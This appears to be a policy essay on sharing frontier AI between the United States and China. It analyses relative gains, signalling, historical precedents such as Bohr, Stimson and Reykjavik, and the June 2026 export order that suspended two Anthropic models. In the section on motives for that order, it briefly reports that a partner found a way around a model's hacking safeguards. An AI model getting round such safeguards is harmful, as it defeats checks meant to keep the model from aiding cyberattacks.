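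In a simple example in the spirit of Powell's argument, again with invented numbers, two rivals each have resources of 100 and an even chance of winning a war, and the winner takes everything. Each cares only about its own resources. Without a deal, an attacker can expect 100 minus the cost of fighting, so neither attacks. Sharing then raises the leader to 110 and the laggard to 115, and the laggard's small advantage gives it a 60 percent chance of winning. If it attacks, it can expect 60 percent of 225, or 135, minus the cost of fighting. It gains by attacking only if the war costs it less than 20.

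If war reduces each side's payoff by 10, the laggard attacks and the leader can expect 80. That is less than the 100 it had before sharing, so it should refuse to share. If war reduces each side's payoff by 30, the laggard does not attack, the leader keeps its 110, and sharing is worthwhile. The gains from sharing and both states' preferences are the same in both cases.

War between the United States and China would be devastating because both have nuclear weapons. By Powell's reasoning, each should therefore not worry much about the other's gains. This may explain why the two countries traded so heavily for decades while their armed forces prepared for war with each other. But AI could make an attack less risky for the side with better systems. If a model could find submarines or disable an enemy's command network, its owner might expect little retaliation. Cyberattacks are already cheap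 and easy to deny. Sharing frontier AI could therefore change both the laggard's chance of winning and the damage it would suffer by attacking.

Grieco thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other sources of concern about relative gains. One such source, dependence, matters for AI. In June 2026, an American order cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. The order involved no force, but it gave other governments a reason to worry about who controls the best systems.

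### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Grieco expected k to be larger when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the deal concerns security, and when the state's own power is declining. He expected the same when a partner can easily turn its gains into further strength in the same field or in others. Sharing a frontier model with China meets nearly all of these conditions. China is a long-standing rival, the military uses are plain, and a model can help build its successor, design weapons and speed up ordinary industry. Whether American power is declining is debatable, but American officials often behave as if a lead of a few months could disappear.

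The leader's own gain is also small. Sharing saves the laggard months of work, but the leader already has the abilities it hands over and gets no technology back. It can gain money, influence, less fear of sabotage and perhaps fewer accidents. If the leader gains 2 and the laggard 20, the leader refuses whenever k is above 0.11, so a government would accept only if it were almost indifferent to its rival's strength.

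Equal gains might not satisfy the leader either, if it cares about ratios. Suppose the leader starts with capabilities of 100 and the laggard with 50. A deal that adds 12.5 to each changes the ratio from 2:1 to 1.8:1. To keep the ratio at 2:1, the leader would have to take two-thirds of the combined gain of 25.

A leader that wants to keep its advantage in AI has a reason to refuse any division of gains that would close the gap, which makes it hard to level the field through sharing. It could still accept a smaller advantage if it gained strength elsewhere or thought that leveling made it safer. Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about sabotage is one reason to think leveling safer, but only for a leader that believes the threat.

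### Payments and swaps

A payment from laggard to leader narrows the gap in their gains by twice the amount paid, because it raises the leader's gain and lowers the laggard's by that amount. If the laggard in the first example paid the leader 2.5, both would gain 12.5, and the leader would accept at any k. A smaller payment is enough when k is moderate. At a k of 4, a payment of about 1.1 makes the leader indifferent between sharing and refusing. Stafford and Trager found that payments often fail to hold a laggard back, but they studied payments from leader to laggard.

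The United States has tried something like this. Babic and Wong report that when Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China, he attached a 25 percent fee on all sales. Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security. The fee did not address that objection. Grieco's formula treats all gains as if they were measured in the same unit, but the fee adds to the Treasury's revenue, while its critics were comparing Chinese and American military strength. The fee would affect that comparison only if the United States could use the money to buy enough security to offset what the chips added to China's. Nvidia says it shipped few H200s, so the fee cannot have raised much in any case.

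Swapping goods that both sides need for their security avoids part of this problem. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into motors, missiles and fighter aircraft, while American companies design the best AI chips. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked renewed sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip than the H200, to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In a continuing trade of chips for minerals, each side can also stop delivering if the other does.

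The remedy is unavailable if the leader trades model weights for minerals. The laggard would have the whole model on the first day, while the leader would be waiting for shipments that could stop at any time. It would be better to trade weights for something the recipient also keeps for good. Two governments could exchange copies of valuable data sets, for instance, or each could hand over a model that was strong where the other's was weak. The second exchange would require the laggard to lead in some field. Chinese models mostly trail by months, and many are already free to download, so China would have trouble finding a model that Washington wanted and did not have.

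A swap could still fail if the two sides valued it differently. Washington may think a year of minerals is worth less than a year of chips, while Beijing thinks the reverse. Each could then reject a deal that an outsider would consider balanced, and more negotiation might not help, since each side gains by exaggerating the value of what it gives up.

### Fear of accidents

A shared danger can raise both states' gains from sharing without changing the gap between them. Suppose that sharing also reduced the risk of an AI disaster by an amount worth 20 to each state. The gains in the first example would rise to 30 and 35. The leader would still gain 5 less than its rival, but refusing would now mean giving up a larger gain. It would therefore refuse only if k, its sensitivity to relative gains, were above 6 instead of 2.

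Lieshout makes a similar point about alliances. A state may hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance, but it will join if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. He criticizes Grieco for ignoring what happens to a state if it refuses. AI that nobody can control could threaten rival states in the same way as a common enemy.

However, a risk from future software is harder to see than a hostile army. The two governments may disagree about how large the danger is, and one that thinks it negligible will add nearly nothing to its side of the calculation. Sharing would also have to reduce the danger. If a second country has a frontier model, something could go wrong there too, and the 20 might then be a loss. Sharing safety methods is easier to defend on these grounds, because they bring W close to V, and the size of k then hardly matters.

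### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

Babic and Wong argue that the two countries are not in a race, because a race is for something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. The owner of an AI model can exclude users, as OpenAI excluded users in China, and one country's use of a model does not prevent another's. They compare the situation to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters do best by cooperating to catch a stag, but each can catch a rabbit alone, and a hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate will settle for the rabbit.

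The comparison to a stag hunt is weak because a stag hunt is defined by how the players rank the outcomes, and the kind of good they seek doesn't determine that ranking. Both countries can use the same model file, but only one can be the sole owner of a decisive model. If a government values sole ownership more than anything cooperation offers, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it also fears an all-out race more than letting its rival win, it is instead in a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

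| Game | A state's best outcome | Its worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both cooperate | It cooperates and its rival competes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | It competes and its rival cooperates | It cooperates and its rival competes |
| Chicken | It competes and its rival cooperates | Both compete |

Concern about relative gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each hunter gets 4 from the stag, 3 from a rabbit, and nothing from waiting for the stag alone. A hunter who cares only about meat should join the hunt if the other is more than 75 percent likely to turn up. With a k of 0.2, the chance has to be above 90 percent, because being left with nothing while the other eats is now worse. With a k above one-third, the hunter prefers the rabbit even if the other is certain to cooperate, because taking it puts the hunter ahead. Cooperation can withstand more rivalry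 when the stag is worth more. If it were worth 10 to each hunter, k would have to exceed about 2.3 before the hunter deserted a reliable partner. This fits Snidal's finding that relative gains do much less harm when the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

Beliefs matter a great deal even when k is low. Babic and Wong quote Trump's claim in July 2025 that America started the AI race and will win it. In a true stag hunt, such talk could bring about the race it describes, because a Chinese government that believed it would have no reason to cooperate. Talk of cooperation does not easily repair the damage. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observes that states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises, since no higher authority binds them.

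Repetition usually helps with this problem, because a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* gives the standard example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 15 over three rounds of mutual betrayal but only 3 over three rounds of cooperation. The post adds that this reasoning fails if one player can eliminate the other, because there is then no next round. In the stag hunt with a k of 0, if a hunter who waits alone loses 20 instead of getting nothing, he should cooperate only if the other is more than 96 percent likely to turn up. A government that thinks the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest is in roughly that position.

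The stag hunt describes some parts of the relationship better than others. One of the shared prizes Babic and Wong list is preventing mistakes, such as a crisis that begins because one side overestimates the other's threat. A government gains little by letting its rival misread an accident as an attack, so both should prefer a working alert system if each expects the other to use it honestly. Frontier models with military uses are different, because a government that received its rival's best model and secretly withheld a better one could gain a great deal. Calling the whole contest a stag hunt implies that trust would be enough to secure an agreement on frontier models, but one or both governments may prefer to cheat even a partner they trust.

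## Does sharing show a rival that a state means no harm?

Two governments that both prefer cooperation can still end up competing, because neither can see what the other prefers. A leader that would cooperate if its rival did and a leader that plans to cheat would make the same friendly promises. Sharing technology convinces a rival only if a hostile leader would not have done the same, even though an act looks like better evidence than a promise.

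### What makes an act convincing

A costly signal is an act that shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would find it too costly. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to send one. They can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilizing troops. They can also tie their hands by making a commitment that would hurt them later if they broke it, for instance because voters would punish them.

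Mobilizing troops shows that a state is willing to fight. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applied the same logic to showing goodwill. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states will. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that what matters is how much a dishonest state would lose by making the same gesture, even though an honest state may lose little.

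Suppose the laggard's trust is worth 6 to the leader, because a trusting laggard will not sabotage the leader's data centers. A peaceful leader that shares a recent model loses 2 in business. A hostile leader that shares it loses 10, because it wanted to use the model to dominate the laggard. Overall, the peaceful leader gains 4 by sharing and the hostile one would lose 4, so only the peaceful one shares. If the laggard had thought there was a 30 percent chance that the leader was peaceful, it can be certain once the leader shares.

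If the offer is an old model instead, a hostile leader might lose only 3 by sharing, and would gain 3 overall if the laggard responded with trust. Both kinds of leader would therefore share, so sharing would not work as a signal. The laggard's estimate would stay at 30 percent, and a careful laggard would withhold its trust.

Real cases probably fall in between. If a quarter of hostile leaders would share the recent model, seeing it shared should raise the rival's estimate that the leader means no harm from 30 to about 63 percent. A hostile leader would share if trust were worth 12 to it, because it would lose only 10 by sharing. Trust is worth most to a leader that needs only a few quiet months to make its lead permanent, so sharing at that stage would be the least convincing.

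### Safe gifts prove little

With very valuable gifts, the problem is that even a peaceful leader may not dare to share its newest model, because the laggard might be hostile.

| Item shared | Cost to a peaceful leader | Cost to a hostile leader | Who shares if trust is worth 6 | What the laggard learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 3 | Both | Nothing |
| Recent model | 2 | 10 | Only the peaceful leader | The leader is peaceful |
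| Newest model | 8 | 20 | Neither | Nothing |

Sharing therefore proves little about a state's intentions unless what it shares is dangerous to give away. The warhead locks of the 1960s belong in the top row, since a hostile United States would also have wanted to prevent an accidental Soviet launch.

Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that the middle row exists. Yoder and Haynes (2020) call this the "Goldilocks problem" in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. (Stafford and Trager's Goldilocks effect concerns the size of the gap between two states.) Kydd's answer is to start with a small deal. In his model, two states deal with each other twice, and the second deal matters more. Peaceful and hostile states lose equally if their partner cheats them, but only a hostile state gains by cheating. A peaceful state is therefore always more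 willing to cooperate, and there is always some first deal that would tempt a hostile state to cheat immediately without scaring off a peaceful one. The less the two states trust each other, the smaller that deal has to be.

Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for a dollar or two at a time. Players knew whether they themselves were peaceful or hostile but knew only the odds for the other player. Peaceful players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves when the first deal was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 percent when it was worth twice as much. Two peaceful players cooperated most often when the first deal was of medium value, as Kydd predicted.

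The students cooperated much less often than he predicted. When players began with a one-in-three chance that the other was peaceful, two peaceful players ended in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time, even with a well-chosen first deal. Yoder and Haynes had set the payoffs to favor cooperation. Unlike the students, governments can talk to each other, but they also have much more to lose.

AI makes a good first deal harder to find. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that a sacrifice that looks large today may look trivial to a state with overwhelming power. Another is that a government's aims change with its personnel, and perhaps as it gains power, so a concession by one administration is weak evidence of what the next will do. Tying its own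 hands with a promise to Beijing may not help the United States much either, because voters might not punish a president who gained by breaking it. *The Manhattan Trap* also doubts that any realistic commitment could change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful, because a rival may doubt that a decisive lead is possible or that the United States is close to one. Such a rival needs only enough reassurance to refrain from starting a war, and perhaps only until it catches up. They also describe "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would leave the leader hardly able to dominate its rival even if it wanted to. Handing over a current model's weights might work better as such a guarantee than as a signal. The leader cannot take the weights back, so a rival with enough chips to use them would not need to know why it received them.

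### What a theft tells each side

A laggard that steals a model learns what the model can do but nothing about the leader's intentions, because it could have stolen from a hostile leader just as well. The theft also makes sharing that model later a poor sign of good intentions, because a hostile leader that knows the laggard already has the model gives up almost nothing by sharing it.

A leader that discovers a theft learns something about the laggard's intentions, but how much depends on how likely it thinks a peaceful but frightened laggard would be to steal. Suppose the leader sees an even chance that the laggard is hostile, and thinks a hostile laggard would steal 90 percent of the time. If it thinks a peaceful but frightened laggard would steal 60 percent of the time, discovering a theft should raise its estimate of hostility only to 60 percent. If it thinks a peaceful laggard would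 steal 10 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to 90 percent.

The thief cannot easily correct the higher estimate. It could say that it wanted the model for business or for its own defense, but Yoder notes that a state with hostile aims has a strong incentive to blame its uncooperative acts on something its rival cares little about. The Chinese claim that distillation is ordinary commercial practice may be sincere, but a hostile government would say the same.

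### Bohr, Stimson and a secret that Stalin knew

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before the two allies had built one. He did not propose to give away technical details. He thought that an early approach might create confidence, while a later one would look like a threat. He met Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August. In September the two leaders rejected the idea of informing the world and called for inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

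The historian Bernstein (1975) writes that Roosevelt chose a partnership with Britain and barred the Soviet Union from knowing about the bomb. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, complained in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944) that Roosevelt had apparently settled postwar atomic relations with Churchill without his American advisers and had thought the matter "only part way through."

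The disclosure that Bohr wanted would probably have been a weak signal of good intentions. American officials had known since 1943 that Soviet agents were spying on the project, although they had not yet discovered Fuchs or Hall. Telling Stalin that the project existed would therefore have given away little, and a hostile government could have done the same. Stalin may have learned more from American silence, because his spies had already told him about the project. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman told him only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and Stalin knew that he meant the atomic bomb.

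In September 1945, when the whole world knew of the bomb, Henry Stimson warned in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) that negotiating with the Soviet Union while wearing the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase its distrust. He proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly, after talks with Britain. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three agreed not to use one without the others' consent. They might also exchange the commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy. Stimson admitted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and could bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner, but he expected one within four to twenty years anyway.

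A United States that wanted to dominate would have given up a lot by stopping production, so this part of the plan was a real signal. The impounded bombs were weaker evidence, because they would have stayed on American soil, where Washington could have taken them back. Stimson also thought that generosity might change Soviet intentions. He wrote that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". In Kydd's model, by contrast, a state's intentions are fixed and its partner tries to discover them.

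The cabinet discussed Stimson's idea on September 21. According to Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), six participants agreed with him outright. Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson objected that the United States might give everything and receive nothing, and two others also opposed sharing. Three wanted to wait, including John Snyder, who suggested using the matter to find out how far other nations would cooperate.

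Stimson told the meeting that there was no secret to give away, because it would come out anyway. This was a strong argument for sharing, but it gave little reason to expect gratitude, since even a hostile state would share a secret that was about to lose its value. Truman also limited the offer by saying that he was thinking only of scientific knowledge, not industrial methods. The US Army had already published a general account of the science in August. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson supported Stimson and noted that his plan did not include revealing how to make the weapon.

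On October 3 Truman told Congress that he would begin talks with Britain and Canada, but that the talks would not cover the manufacture of the bomb. Stimson had warned that Moscow would not take seriously a proposal from an international group with many small members. The question nevertheless went to the United Nations, where the Baruch Plan failed. Nobody made Stimson's direct offer, so the case does not show whether Stalin would have believed it. He had already ordered a crash program and might well have taken the offer as an attempt to slow it down.

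### Missile defense and milk factories

Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research program on defenses against ballistic missiles, including defenses based in space. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and then use such a system to stop the Soviet Union's remaining missiles. Reagan directly offered to share the system at the 1985 Geneva summit, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American history site.

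Reagan tried again at Reykjavik in October 1986. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for October 11 records that he offered to sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defense as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. He said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or "even milk factories", and that sharing high technology would be a second American Revolution. Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought the benefits would not be shared. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

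Reagan gave up very little by making the promise, because there was no working system to share. A president who was planning a first strike would have promised the same thing. A treaty would have constrained the United States to some extent, but a later president would probably have had to carry it out. Gorbachev instead looked at what Washington was already refusing to sell. Selling him a milk factory would have proved nothing, since a hostile state could safely sell one, but the refusal was more informative because a state that withholds something harmless seems unlikely to give away something decisive.

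Another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, from the next morning, records Reagan explaining that he would share the research "out of our own self-interest", since a technology that everyone had would threaten no one. He had also reminded Gorbachev that the United States had offered to put its bombs under international control when no other country had any. Reagan saw this offer, the Baruch Plan, as proof of American restraint, but it had not reassured Moscow at the time.

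Gorbachev asked for a different kind of evidence. He wanted both countries to confine work on space-based defenses to laboratories for ten years, which would have hindered a United States seeking superiority. Reagan refused, repeating that the defenses would be available to the Soviets and saying he had pledged not to give up SDI, according to the State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986). A peaceful president could have made that pledge too, so the refusal revealed little about American intentions. Gorbachev nevertheless told the press afterwards that Washington wanted military superiority through SDI (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

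The two governments came to trust each other more without sharing missile defense. In December 1987 they signed a treaty to destroy their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. In Moscow the following May, Reagan withdrew his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire", as Hunt and Reynolds recount in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*. The treaty required both sides to give up weapons right away, while Reagan's offer to share missile defense would have required a sacrifice only years later.

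### How Beijing and Washington read each other

Neither the United States nor China has offered the other a frontier model, so each has had only smaller gestures to interpret. In July 2025, when Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip to China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over whether the chip had hidden backdoors, and Nvidia denied that it did. Lutnick's remark had already given Chinese officials an openly stated, unfriendly motive for the sales.

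That same month Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI and warned that a few countries and companies might monopolize the technology. Washington had just published an action plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

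American officials have some reason to discount Chinese openness, because China gives up little by sharing its models while they trail American ones. In Yoder's work on changing power, a rising state may also cooperate because others can still constrain it, so its present conduct is weak evidence of what it would do with fewer constraints. Washington would learn much more about China's intentions if Chinese companies took the lead and went on publishing their best models.

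Beijing can discount American gestures in the same way. A Chinese official could cite the November 2026 limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad as Gorbachev cited the milk factories. But the comparison is imperfect because chips have military uses, so even a peaceful government might restrict them if it feared a hostile China.

Agreeing to an incident channel proves little about either government's intentions, because warnings about runaway AI would help a hostile state too. A government's silence after a serious incident would reveal more, although a company might be to blame for it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warned in 2023 that private companies lead much of AI innovation and may not share their government's motives. If a company hid an accident from Washington, Beijing could mistake the silence for an American decision. Patell and Guest cite a study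 which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

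## What in law and domestic politics blocks sharing with a rival?

Most of the legal barriers to sharing AI models with China are rules that the executive branch wrote and could rewrite. Congress has not banned such sharing in the way that the McMahon Act banned sharing atomic secrets. A single letter from the Commerce Department can decide which foreigners use a private American laboratory's models, so Chinese military researchers who treat such a laboratory as an arm of the state have a point about exports.

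### When showing technology counts as exporting it

American export controls on commercial technology rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security applies through regulations. The bureau can put an item on a control list, which means exporters need a license to send it to certain countries, or require a license for particular buyers and uses. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that a certain kind of transaction now needs a license. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that usually precedes a new rule.

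Under the U.S. "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A company that showed controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in California would need the same license as for sending it to China, unless the engineer was a U.S. permanent resident. If the joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose were in the United States, it could need a license for each Chinese researcher who worked with controlled technology.

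The regulations generally exempt published information and research that scientists intend to publish, so American researchers can explain a safety method at a conference with Chinese colleagues in the room. The same exemption covers open-weight models. A company may therefore publish a model for every government in the world to download, but could need a license to give the same file to one Chinese laboratory in confidence.

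The Biden administration tried to control model weights directly through its last chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which added entry 4E091 to the control list to cover the weights of the most capable closed models. TIMEWELL, a Japanese site, puts the threshold at about 10^26 operations in training. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, according to JD Supra (2025), but the Trump administration had abandoned the rule by then.

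The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented chips, formally rescinded it and noted that it had "never been enforced". The rescission also removed the entry for model weights, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, so weights no longer have their own entry on the list. A company sending a closed model to a Chinese customer would still have to check that the customer was not on a blacklist or working for the military, and Commerce could stop the transfer with a letter.

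### Eighteen days in June

Commerce used such a letter in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a much smaller group Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards against hacking removed.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered its own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its other models kept working. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls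 on a particular frontier model.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). His letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. A Chinese citizen working for an American bank on the list could use Mythos 5, while a British bank could not. The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

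On June 30 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic would give federal agencies its frontier models to test before release.

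### Three accounts of the motive

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took part in Amazon's contacts with the government about the flaw, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

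Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass technique, which essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every such bypass, so recalling models on this ground would stop nearly all new releases.

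Semafor, citing one anonymous source, reported that the White House had a second motive, its suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter with it.

Critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the June order. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, but Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute.

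The safeguards account has the most support, since both sides agree that officials complained about a bypass, and officials restored access once Anthropic made promises about security. None of the three accounts explains very well why the order was so broad. If Semafor's source was right, Washington responded to a suspected leak to China by cutting off its allies, even though banning Canadians and Japanese does little to stop a Chinese intruder who gets in through a stolen account.

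### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Commerce never made its reasons public, but Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The department relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia. That regulation doesn't obviously apply to a French student. The department also cited a power in the 2018 act to set interim controls on emerging technology.

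Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what the government might have been controlling. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. That would justify filtering the answers, but a ban on all foreign use would require showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

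The government's case is weakest on the third possibility, that using the model is itself an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. The bureau stated in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. It has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and a person who types a question to Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

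Commerce could answer that access ultimately amounts to release, because a rival can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay replies that a skilled engineer can, with much slow work, partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed export rule leaves finished programs out. If access to a program isn't a release even though it can be copied this way, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a release either.

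Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's case for the order, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that an official who fears a dangerous release may reasonably stop it first and settle the technical questions later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) accepts that "is informed" letters are common, mostly for chip equipment going to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

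A legal technology company sued the government on June 23. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so a court may never decide the question. This worries Hoefer because a series of private letters can become policy without debate.

If remote use is not an export, an American company could sell a Chinese ministry access to its best model without government permission, unless other rules barred sales to that ministry. If it is an export, Washington could require a license for every Chinese user. The November rule on rented chips is closer to the second view, since it restricts remote use of computing power.

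### What Congress has forbidden

The clearest ban on working with China concerns space. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Virginia congressman who chaired the committee that funds NASA, added a clause to a spending law. The clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, bars NASA and the White House science office from using their funds to cooperate bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company unless Congress specifically authorizes it. Congress has kept it in its annual spending laws since.

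The ban exempts an activity if NASA certifies to Congress in advance, after consulting the FBI, that the activity will not transfer sensitive technology or knowingly involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. NASA used this exception in 2023 so that researchers it funds could apply to study the moon rocks that China's Chang'e-5 probe had brought back, and two American universities were among the applicants China chose in 2025. The ban did not stop China from building its own space station, and it may have strengthened the case in Beijing for doing so.

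The White House tested the ban in its first year. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, hosted Chinese officials in May 2011 after the Justice Department concluded that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that his office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on hosting them. Nobody took the dispute to court, so how far a spending ban can keep a president from talking to China remains unsettled.

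No such clause covers the Commerce, State or Treasury Departments, which is one reason Bessent can lead the Super Intelligence Dialogue. But the White House science office also works on AI policy, and it would need the certification for a joint project with China.

Several bills of 2025 and 2026 would go further.

| Bill | What it would do | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act | Ban trade, investment and joint research in AI with China | Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in January 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee |
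| SAFE Research Act | Deny federal science funding to researchers who work with institutions tied to China and other adversaries | The House put it in the 2025 defense bill, but the final version left it out |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China | A House committee approved it in January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely | The House passed it in January 2026 |

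The fourth bill had not become law by mid-November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Any of these bills that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Hawley's bill, the broadest, would probably outlaw joint safety research as well as a joint laboratory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the necessary power. It then issued the November rule without the act. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule, so the courts may hear that argument too.

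All four bills would restrict ties with China, and members of Congress have little to gain from sponsoring a bill to expand them. A member who votes to share a model with Beijing takes the blame for whatever the Chinese army does with it, but gets no credit for an accident that sharing prevented. Congress did vote in 1958 to share nuclear weapon designs with Britain, but that was much easier to defend because Britain was an ally and already had its own hydrogen bomb.

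### Talking about the lead

American leaders mostly describe AI as something the country owns and must protect. In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also said "Americans invented SI". He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). On the day Commerce lifted the June controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most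 advanced models to nuclear weapons.

Such talk makes it harder for a president to share later, because voters who have heard that the lead is a national achievement and the technology a kind of weapon will see any transfer as a loss. They would more easily accept an agreement on accidents, since Trump's talk of "bad elements" leaves room for one. He announced "joint guardrails" a day after the speech, which suggests that he sees no conflict between such an agreement and his talk of the lead.

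The dispute inside the government is about how much to sell. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. Agencies seldom announce that others wrote their rules, and Bessent's public complaint about Lutnick's Commerce Department in the same month makes it likely that the department had been reluctant.

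### Who pays for the controls

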